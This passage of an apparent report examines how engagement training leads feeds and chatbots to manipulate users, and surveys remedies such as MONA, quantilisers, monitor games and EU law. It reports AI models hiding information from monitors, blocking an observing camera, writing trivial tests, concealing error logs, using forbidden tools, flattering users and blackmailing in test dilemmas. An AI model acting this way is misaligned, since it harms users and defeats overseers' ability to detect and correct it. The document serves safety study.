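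The case is therefore mainly evidence that training on ratings will exploit a familiar weakness when the company measures return visits precisely and barely measures harm. It gives little support to the idea that such training discovers weaknesses unknown to psychology. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, its former employees and people in crisis, who all have reasons to tell the story in a particular way. Adler has warned, in a post quoted by Santa Clara University, that companies are more likely to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

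Courts can compel companies to produce internal documents and can rule on what those companies knew. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. The jurors concluded that the companies had deliberately designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive and were aware of it, according to This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026), a digest of an NPR report. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on features that engineers choose and can see, such as endless scrolling and constant notifications, so the verdict, if it stands, concerns options that the companies knew about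 and kept.

No comparable finding exists yet for chatbots. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company on 14 October. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also cite whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known of the dangers. The suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

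These are allegations. In a reply printed in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens (2026)*, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said no system can be perfect. The states claim OpenAI engineered the agreeableness to win users' trust, whereas OpenAI has described it as a side effect that its tests failed to catch. The internal messages about HH could help show which account is right, especially if they reveal whether anyone connected the rise in daily returns with the flattery before the launch.

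## Changing what the system is rewarded for

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to test its models for sycophancy before launch. Such tests catch only behaviour that someone thought to look for. If a company instead changes the training so that manipulation is rewarded less, the overseer doesn't have to recognise every manipulative option. All the known ways of doing this will probably reduce engagement somewhat, and each relies on the overseer getting something else right.

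### Shortening the horizon

In the two-session example, item B gets 0.4 clicks in the first session, compared with 0.5 for item A, and gets more clicks overall only because it changes the user. If training counts only a single session, A scores higher. But training then also gives the system no reason to recommend anything whose benefits come later, such as a language course with a dull first lesson.

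Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep some of that foresight. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by the reward it earns now plus the rewards expected later. MONA uses

score = immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. If B is a language course, the overseer might add 0.2, and B beats A by 0.6 to 0.5. If B is a game that people struggle to put down, the overseer has no reason to add anything, and A wins. The overseer only needs to see no benefit in the game, not to realise that it is manipulative.

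The Google DeepMind team tested MONA on three tasks in which a system could cheat over several steps. In one, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never penalised this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

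The monitor probably didn't cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it in the tone. The researchers think the original model was already disinclined to mention nationality.

The other two tasks gave similar results. In one, a model had to write tests and then a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on tests it hadn't written. In the other task, a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could score twice by first blocking the camera that watched the hole. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera, while fully short-sighted ones did not. These are small demonstrations. Both language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers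 had told the coding model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

A system trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

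The method also fails if approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed model made from the rewritten text. The model in training soon learned to sway those decisions through tone. A company that based approval on observed or simulated return visits would make the same mistake, because B would again get credit for changing the user. Because approval comes from the overseer, the system also has an incentive to impress the overseer as well as the user.

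Shortening the learner's horizon achieves little if the company chooses between versions using tests that run for weeks. But short tests miss changes that wear people out, as Facebook's extra notifications did. A company could select versions with short tests and use long tests only to reject such changes, giving no credit for later gains. Clickbait that raises engagement in the first session but lowers it in the next would fail the long test, while B would already have failed the short one.

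### Scoring as if the user had not changed

A long horizon is less dangerous if the system is not rewarded for changing people. Item B wins by 1.2 clicks to 1.0 because the user's taste for it grows. If we score it by the user's original preferences, item B is worth 0.4 in each session, or 0.8 in total, and it loses.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this idea into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political beliefs are an example. The method has three steps:

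1. The designer decides what is delicate and chooses a default way for the system to behave.
2. The designer estimates how the delicate part would develop under the default.
3. Training scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part had developed that way, whatever the action really does to it.

The system then has no incentive to change the user's preferences. The designer doesn't have to decide which preferences are good, or know how the system might change them.

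In a toy example, an agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path, or 1 point for taking a long path, because the ice cream melts on the way. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training favours pushing. The method instead scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. But if the agent pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. Similarly, a feed trained this way would have no incentive to make users anxious, but it could still exploit anxiety it had caused by accident.

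The result also depends on the default. If the default holds the user's preferences fixed, B scores 0.8. If their interest in B would have grown to 0.8 anyway, perhaps because their friends were taking it up, B scores 1.2 and wins. That seems fair, since the feed isn't responsible for the growth. But a company that uses its existing feed as the default will treat any change the feed already causes as natural.

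Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested three defaults in Krueger's simulated news site. All three slowed the drift in readers' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is enough only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, which the researchers say is hard to prove. The scores also combine what users saw with preferences they never had, so no experiment can measure them beyond a single step without further assumptions. Designers have to estimate them, usually in a simulation.

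Carroll and colleagues added a penalty to the engagement reward instead of replacing it entirely. Their reward gave equal weight to engagement, to how much users would have valued the same items with their initial tastes, and to how much they would have valued them with the tastes they would have had under random recommendations.

| Long-horizon system | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
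| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

As expected, the penalised system did much better by the standards it was trained on. A short-sighted system with the same penalty reached a total of only 12.90, so a longer horizon can help users once the reward accounts for changes in them. The penalised system did almost as well, reaching 15.52, when the researchers trained it on a model of users learned from past records, so a company could avoid experimenting on real people during training.

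The penalty reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but ByteDance celebrated a gain of 0.04%, so few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily. A penalty of this kind also counts against good changes. If someone comes to love a language course, the system gets no credit for that change when it is scored by their earlier tastes.

The list of delicate things may be the weakest point when the overseer cannot see all of the system's options. The overseer no longer has to list every way the system could influence people, but still has to list everything about them that it might affect. If the list includes political views but omits sleep, a feed may still be rewarded for keeping users awake.

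The same method could protect the overseer's own sources of information. Suppose the chatbot in the example conceals its manipulation by interfering with a log, which lowers the overseer's chance of noticing from 0.3 to 0.1. If training scored every action as if the log were intact, concealed manipulation would earn 13 − 20 × 0.3 = 7, less than the 10 for honesty. The method would not deter manipulation that is subtle from the start, because an intact log wouldn't reveal it either.

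### Rewarding considered judgements

A company can also reward the system based on users' considered judgments instead of their clicks. It might ask a sample of users whether a conversation was worth their time, or ask again a month later. Few people answer surveys, so the company would train a model to predict the answers and reward the system when the predicted answers are favourable.

Unlike a count of replies, surveys can distinguish a grateful reply from a furious one, and they may reveal harm that the overseer has missed. In the Twitter study, participants wanted fewer of the political tweets that the engagement ranking showed them. But predictions of survey answers are themselves a proxy, and an optimiser may learn to exploit errors in them, as Meta's version 12 did with its reward model. The timing of the survey also matters, because a survey at the end of a conversation would reward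 a pleasant ending, just as training on hearts taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye.

The system may also have influenced the person who answers, which is a deeper problem. Suppose that users' judgements of A and B match their click rates, and that after the second session they judge both sessions by their current tastes. Users who saw A still value it at 0.5 each time, while users who saw B now value it at 0.8 and apply that value to the first session too.

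| Whose preferences count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time of each session | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The user's before the first session | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The user's after the second session | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Asking people later whether they endorse their choice triples B's lead. This works best against influence that wears off, such as the excitement that leads someone to place a bet they regret in the morning. If the influence lasts, waiting makes the answer less useful.

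*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem formally. It replaces the single reward function in the usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ represents the person's current preferences and the AI's actions can change θ. The paper compares eight natural objectives for such an AI and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. For example, a company could require an item to score best under both the user's original and later preferences. This would exclude B if it were a compulsive game, but it would also exclude B if it were a language course with the same numbers.

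Developers could also show evaluators a reply's likely consequences before they judge it. Liang and others proposed this in 2025 as a remedy for sycophancy, using simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues prefer judgements made in advance, because feedback based on outcomes can reward a system for cheating over several steps. Today's feeds and chatbots are more likely to find quick tricks than long plans, so for them, showing evaluators the consequences may do more good than harm. It still fails if the consequences are misleading, as in the simulated advice experiment, where harmful choices turned out pleasantly.

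### Limiting the search

The remedies so far change the score and leave the search as strong as before. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed weakening the search instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantiliser. The quantiliser starts from a base distribution, a set of actions weighted by how likely an ordinary actor (such as a human editor) would be to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights.

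With q = 0.1, the quantiliser picks from the top tenth. Actions in the top tenth become ten times as likely as in the base distribution, and the rest never happen. In general,

chance that the quantiliser picks an action ≤ chance in the base distribution ÷ q

Expected harm is the sum of each action's chance times its harm, so it can rise by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose that 0.5% of ordinary plans are manipulative in ways the overseer does not recognise, as in the earlier example. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser picks a manipulative plan at most 5% of the time, and reaches 5% only if all the manipulative plans are in the top tenth. A search that always takes the best of 1,000 plans picks a manipulative one 99.3% of the time. The quantiliser's limit doesn't depend on how many plans it considers or on whether the overseer recognises any of the manipulative ones.

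However, it gives up the very best plans, including honest ones. A company that wants more engagement can lower q, but this raises the limit to 50% at q = 0.01 and to 100% at q = 0.005, which offers no protection.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Ordinary behaviour may be acceptable on average only because of a few very good actions that the proxy undervalues. For example, a chatbot reply that persuades someone to see a doctor may do a great deal of good but produce only a minute of engagement, so the quantiliser would discard it. Carey proved that quantilisation has the best guarantee when there is a limit on how much the proxy can undervalue an action. If the proxy can be wrong without limit in both directions, only plain imitation of ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.

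Carey also tried quantilisers on three games in which full optimisers were known to exploit the score. In a pinball game, one agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. The quantilisers, which learned from recordings of people playing, beat the full optimisers at the intended task in all three games. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two games, and in the third only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. So in these experiments most of the protection came from copying people, and choosing the better recordings added little.

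The risk of manipulation accumulates over a chatbot's replies, which is a serious weakness. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being manipulative, a conversation of 50 replies has a 92% chance of containing at least one manipulative reply (1 − 0.95^50). At the base rate of 0.5% per reply, the chance is 22%. Treating the whole conversation as one action doesn't help, because multiplying 22% by the same factor of ten gives more than 100%.

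Retraining creates a similar problem. If a company uses the quantiliser's output as the next round's base distribution, the limit rises from 0.5% to 5% and then to 50%, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. Meta's chat team went through fifteen rounds. The base distribution therefore has to stay fixed, and it should come from behaviour that nobody has optimised for engagement.

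### Training on explained principles

A company could also stop training on users' ratings and instead teach the model what good behaviour is and why. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that explains the reasons for most of its guidance. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this approach on fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. (A token is a word or part of one.)

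| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader assessment. The researchers had Claude rewrite each reply in these examples to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a different experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

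These results are encouraging for options that overseers cannot see. A model that has learned why it is wrong to bypass people's judgement might refuse to use a new trick that no overseer has listed, but only if it recognises that the trick bypasses their judgement. A model that would never blackmail anyone may not recognise that a slightly clingy goodbye is also manipulative.

Evidence on how far such training generalises is mixed. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Earlier, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) had found that training small models on documents about well-behaved AIs made them better behaved. In a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, *How far does alignment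 midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on such documents scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

The content and order of the training may explain some of the difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Kutasov's team also saw poor generalisation when they trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and a better result with the advice. Explaining principles therefore looks more promising than demonstrations alone, but an overseer can't assume that the principles will carry over to an untested product.

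No one in these studies went on to train the model for engagement, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages it. In the simulated therapy setting, ordinary safety examples did little to offset the effect of rewarding the model for user ratings. Nobody has repeated that experiment with explained principles. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that principles have to replace the engagement reward, and that the company must also stop choosing between versions based on how often users return. When OpenAI launched the flattering update, its written rules already discouraged sycophancy.

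### Options that work within a single session

Many of the quickest tricks can work without changing users' preferences. Suppose that item C plays on a worry the user already has. It gets 0.6 clicks per session and leaves their preferences unchanged, but on reflection they would value it at only 0.2 per session. Item A gets 0.5 clicks per session, and users value it at 0.5.

| What training rewards | A | C | Winner |
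|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks in one session | 0.5 | 0.6 | C |
| Clicks in both sessions, with original preferences | 1.0 | 1.2 | C |
| Considered judgement, if users see through C | 1.0 | 0.4 | A |
| Considered judgement, if C makes users value it at 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | C |

Shortening the horizon and holding preferences fixed both fail against C, because C gains nothing from later sessions or altered tastes. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in individual replies. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a chatbot's step is one reply instead of one session, MONA removes the incentive to build up pressure over twenty replies, but a single flattering reply is still rewarded.

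Considered judgement works against C if users can recognise what it did to them. Explained principles might work if the model recognises C. The quantiliser is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on anybody recognising C. It makes C rarer only if C was rare to begin with, and even then it doesn't exclude it.

A company could combine the two by having a quantiliser rank plans by users' considered judgement instead of clicks. If users saw through four-fifths of the unrecognised manipulative plans and their answers pushed those out of the top tenth, the remaining fifth, 0.1% of all plans, could make up at most 1% of choices. If users saw through none of them, the limit would still be 5%.

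## Giving the overseer a better view

A quantiliser can make unrecognised manipulation rarer, but it doesn't improve the overseer's knowledge. Other remedies are meant to do that, and they differ most in whether they could reveal an option the overseer had never thought of.

### Correcting for what the evaluator cannot see

Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues traced both deceptive inflation and overjustification partly to this false assumption, and then tried dropping it. In their modified method, the developer specifies the evaluator's belief B about what happened, given each log. Training then estimates the true returns G by fitting their averages under B to the evaluator's choices, and rewards the system according to G instead of the averages.

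The researchers tested this with simulated evaluators in four cases. Two used the assistant that installs a driver and then a second piece of software. The other two used an assistant that installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can choose a setting that produces a long log, which the evaluator would rather not read.

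| Task | What the evaluator makes of a log with no message | Ordinary training | Training that models the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second package | Even odds of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| Second package | Probably a hidden failure | Attempts an installation that will probably fail | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy | Probably a success | Skips NumPy | Installs it normally (best) |
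| NumPy | Probably skipped | Installs it with the long log | Installs it normally (best) |

Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four cases, while the changed method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the first of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't determine the right answer.

The same problem explains the failure in the top row. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and values each at 11. Values of 2 with error messages on and 20 with them off would lead to the same choices, because their average is also 11.

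The better choice depends on which set of values is used. Suppose the installation has an even chance of success, and that a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −9, as before. Under the true values, leaving messages on is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 on average, and switching them off is worth 1. Under the other set, leaving them on is worth −1 and switching them off 5.5. More comparisons can't show which set is right, because they only measure the same average more precisely.

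Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the values that could arise from rewards for the individual states the system passes through and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. In the NumPy task no such change exists, so enough feedback determines the values up to a constant. They also proved that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values. When ambiguity remains, some values that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

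The method can correct for a hidden failure that evaluators suspect, but it can't reveal a form of influence they have never considered. Their beliefs give that influence a probability of zero, so its value never enters any average. Their feedback then contains no information about it, except through features it shares with things they have considered.

Even for known tricks, the developer has to know what evaluators believe, which varies from person to person. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them. They also mention combining many partial observations, which are easy to get, with a few full ones, which are harder to get. That would work well for software, where someone can inspect the machine afterwards, but a full observation of a conversation would have to include its effect on the user.

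### Asking the model what it knows

Evaluators could also question the system about what they can't see. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting honest answers "eliciting latent knowledge", where latent means hidden from the person who asks. Even an overseer who can't name the options they are worried about could ask why an update made people return more often.

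Training can fail to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what the evaluator would conclude, because both can give the same answers throughout. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the second an evaluation simulator. In the paper's example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether a piece of code is correct. If every training label is right, both models score perfectly. When code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest model calls the code faulty, while the simulator calls it correct.

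The equivalent for a chatbot is a model trained to classify conversations as manipulative or not. Even if reviewers had judged every training example correctly, a model that had learned to simulate the reviewers would miss a new kind of manipulation that they would not recognise.

Friedl and colleagues begin with a hopeful result. Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent's best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. That suggests rewarding true answers. But they go on to prove two theorems about agents that behave optimally under any change of circumstances:

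- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and these follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. Copying the mistakes earns more than honesty does.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, unless something in the method favours honest agents over others that score equally well.

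The paper's title is stronger than its second theorem, which shows that an honest agent can't be guaranteed but doesn't give the probability of a dishonest one. Perhaps honest reporting is simpler to learn and training usually produces it. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as feedback based on a model's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work but offer no solution.

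They also assume that every question is about a variable that both the developers and the AI can name. This leaves out the hardest case for the overseer, a kind of influence that people have no concept for. It isn't obvious what an honest answer would be in that case.

Some evidence suggests that models contain information that their answers leave out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers have identified, without labelled examples, patterns in models' internal activity that track the truth. The paper proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, so that once deployed it can be asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator. But no evaluator used in training is ideal, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly beyond the best of them. Friedl and colleagues'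 second theorem concerns this kind of extrapolation.

An honest model is also limited to reporting what it represents, and nothing suggests that Meta's chatbot represented why its goodbyes earned hearts. If asked why it kept saying goodbye, an honest version might have answered that it was being friendly. Eliciting knowledge could therefore help more against a system that plans its influence than against one in which training has only made an effective phrase more likely.

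### Rewarding a second model for finding deception

A monitor doesn't need the first model's cooperation. Li and colleagues designed a game around one. It has two players and a referee:

1. The agent does a task and earns the observed reward, which depends on what the evaluator can see.
2. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and writes an accusation of deception, or reports that it found none.
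3. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's report and gives it a score V. A correct accusation supported by the record scores +c, a correct report of no deception scores 0, and anything else scores −c.

The monitor's objective is to maximise V, while the agent's is to maximise its observed reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the researchers set negative scores to zero when calculating the penalty so that the agent gains nothing from a false accusation.

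With a perfect verifier, Li and colleagues proved that the agent won't deceive when both players do the best they can, provided that an honest policy is among the truly best ones and the penalty is large enough. For every deceptive policy π and an honest best policy π*, with Δ again standing for evaluation error, the requirement is

λ × average V of the best possible accusation > Δ(π) − Δ(π*)

In the chatbot example, manipulation keeps the user for 14 minutes but is worth 4, so its evaluation error is 10, while honesty has no error. With c = 1 and evidence in every manipulative conversation, λ must exceed 10. If only half of those conversations contain evidence, λ must exceed 20. The condition is stricter than necessary here, since an average penalty of just over 4 would make honesty score higher.

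A real verifier makes mistakes. Let ε be the largest gap between its average score for any report and the score a perfect verifier would give. When there is no deception, the right report should score 0 and a false accusation −c. At worst, errors lower the first to −ε and raise the second to −c + ε. The right report still scores higher if

−ε > −c + ε, which gives ε < c/2

When there is deception, the gap between right and wrong is 2c, so the same limit is more than enough. The guarantee also requires a stricter penalty condition, because the verifier's errors can weaken the penalty too.

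The researchers tried the game in three settings. In a role-play, a user questioned an agent that had a secret aim or had made a mistake only it knew about. In a search task, the agent could get the answers from a forbidden source. In a shopping task, it had two tools it was not supposed to use. The agents were small open models that had first been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to do well by any means. In the search task, this training led them to use the forbidden source almost every time. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the best result from any alternative, including no further training, and the second is the result from the monitor game.

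| Measure | Gemma 3, 4B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in the role-play | 60.4% → 6.3% | 22.4% → 9.4% | 18.1% → 7.2% |
| Search successes without the forbidden source | 21.3% → 38.2% | 27.6% → 46.8% | 37.6% → 47.4% |
| Shopping successes without the restricted tools | 17.2% → 67.2% | 15.6% → 79.7% | 80.5% → 85.9% |

The game did best in every comparison, but its lead was smallest with the largest model (8 billion parameters). In the shopping task, the lead shrank from 64 points to 5, so it is hard to say how much the method would help with a commercial model. Training the monitor alongside the agent often made a large difference. With the largest agent, an untrained monitor left deception in the role-play at 96.6%, though in the shopping task it did almost as well as the trained one. Fixed monitors sometimes worked at first but lost their effect as the agent's training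 continued.

An overseer may only have monitors that are less capable than its system. In the role-play, a 3-billion-parameter monitor still kept the largest agent's deception down to 5.6%, although it usually needed more training to catch up. The verifier also needed careful design, and it normally starts by checking that the monitor's quotations appear in the record. Without that check in the search task, it approved about half of the flawed accusations, its estimated error rose from 0.18c to 1.01c, and the agent used the forbidden source 99.9% of the time. This fits the theory, because the error was above the theory's limit of 0.5c.

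The monitor doesn't need a list of tricks, so it could in principle describe one that the overseer had never considered. But the verifier accepts only what the record supports. Li and colleagues define a policy as faithful if no correct accusation can be drawn from the record, so a manipulative chatbot that leaves no evidence there would count as faithful.

### Words without their effects

A monitor that reads a chatbot's transcript misses much of the evidence, because the transcript contains the words but not their effect on the user. The same sentence, "I'll be here whenever you need me", may comfort one person and keep another from phoning a friend. In the simulated-feedback experiment, the judge recognised some encouragement as harmful only when it was also told that the user was gullible. Li and colleagues' tests don't raise this problem, because using a forbidden source is wrong regardless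 of how anyone feels about it.

Giving the monitor more to read would help. It could read a user's conversations over several months, though this would considerably reduce the user's privacy. Or it could start from the results of outcome monitoring. If these showed that a new version made people sleep worse, the monitor could compare conversations from the old and new versions and propose explanations, which the company could then test on new users. Because the search would begin with the harm, it could find an option that nobody had named. The verifier's job would have to change, however, because the evidence for an accusation would come from the experiment instead of a quotation.

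### What monitors can read in current models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. For several years, the most useful extra evidence has been the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitors that read this reasoning, but warns that they let some misbehaviour through and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

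Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than AISI expected. In his update for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading models' internal activity can't yet fully make up for this loss of monitorability.

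These developments have led Anthropic's team to focus more on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but has turned to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It already runs some monitors based on internal activity, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Most of this work is about agents that use tools, where a monitor can block a harmful action before it takes effect. It applies less well to manipulation by a chatbot, because the action is the reply itself. Written reasoning may also be a poor guide to manipulation. The chatbot trained on simulated ratings nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and a feed's ranking network writes no reasoning.

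Inspecting the AI's internal activity could work for both, and a tool that turned this activity into plain descriptions might reveal something the overseer hadn't asked about. The overseer would still have to recognise why it mattered, because a description such as "expects the user to reply if the question is left open" might look like good conversational manners.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

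People outside the company may notice what its own staff miss. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks such as serious harm to mental well-being. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests. A national regulator assesses their application and sends the request to the company, which may ask for changes if it doesn't hold the data or if access would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

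Outside specialists might recognise manipulative options that others miss. A sleep specialist would look at late-night sessions, and a gambling specialist would recognise patterns of reward that an engineer might take for good design. Outsiders also have no stake in the engagement figures. Results of past A/B tests would be especially valuable to them, since the company has already assigned the users at random.

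But applicants have to explain which risk they want to study and why they need the data, so they must already suspect something. They can also get only what the company has recorded. Article 40 doesn't require a platform to survey its users or keep some of them on an old version, and without such measures the data may contain little besides clicks. Article 40 covers a chatbot only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine, and lawmakers wrote those categories with older products in mind.

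### The ban on techniques beyond a person's consciousness

The EU's AI Act comes closer than most laws to addressing unseen options. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they meet several further conditions. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban two days later.

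The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out what a regulator would have to show:

- A company sold, supplied or used the AI system.
- The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must have appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision and led to one they would not otherwise have made.
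- The result was significant harm, or was reasonably likely to be.
- A plausible causal link connects the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

The rule applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, finds the same in the draft guidelines. The rule can therefore cover a system that has learned a trick in training that its makers don't know about. It makes an exception when the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it.

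Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines exclude from the ban companion systems designed to increase engagement, provided they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. A separate prohibition, in Article 5(1)(b), covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The guidelines' examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list loneliness or gullibility, so a case about the kind of user the simulated chatbot learned to target would usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

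The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques are images that flash past too quickly to notice, sounds masked by other sounds, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. An investigator who suspects one of these can examine the file. It is much harder to prove the use of an unnamed technique that neither the user nor the overseer perceives.

Suppose a shopping assistant used slightly altered photographs that raised the share of people choosing an expensive loan from 50% to 52%, about the size of the smallest effect in the image experiments. Of every 52 people who took the loan, 50 would have taken it anyway, so the chance that the photographs changed any one borrower's mind is about 4%, and no borrower could credibly claim that they did. A randomised comparison with about 10,000 people in each group could reveal the effect, and Article 5 does cover effects on groups. But the guidelines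 require a substantial impact and exclude minor influence, so the company could argue that two percentage points is too small an effect.

The case is different if the small average comes from a large effect on a few people. A chatbot that seriously harms 2% of its users and none of the rest might well meet the significant-harm condition, since the guidelines consider how severe the harm is and how vulnerable the people are. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that EU consumer law usually judges a practice by its likely influence on an average consumer, a standard that may be of little use when a system personalises its messages. The regulator would have to identify the 2%, and would probably need the company's records to do it.

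This gives companies mixed incentives. A company that compares its users' sleep, debts and friendships across versions can cite those comparisons as preventive steps, but the records could also prove a breach. If it makes no such comparisons, its defence is weaker, but a regulator has much less evidence to find.
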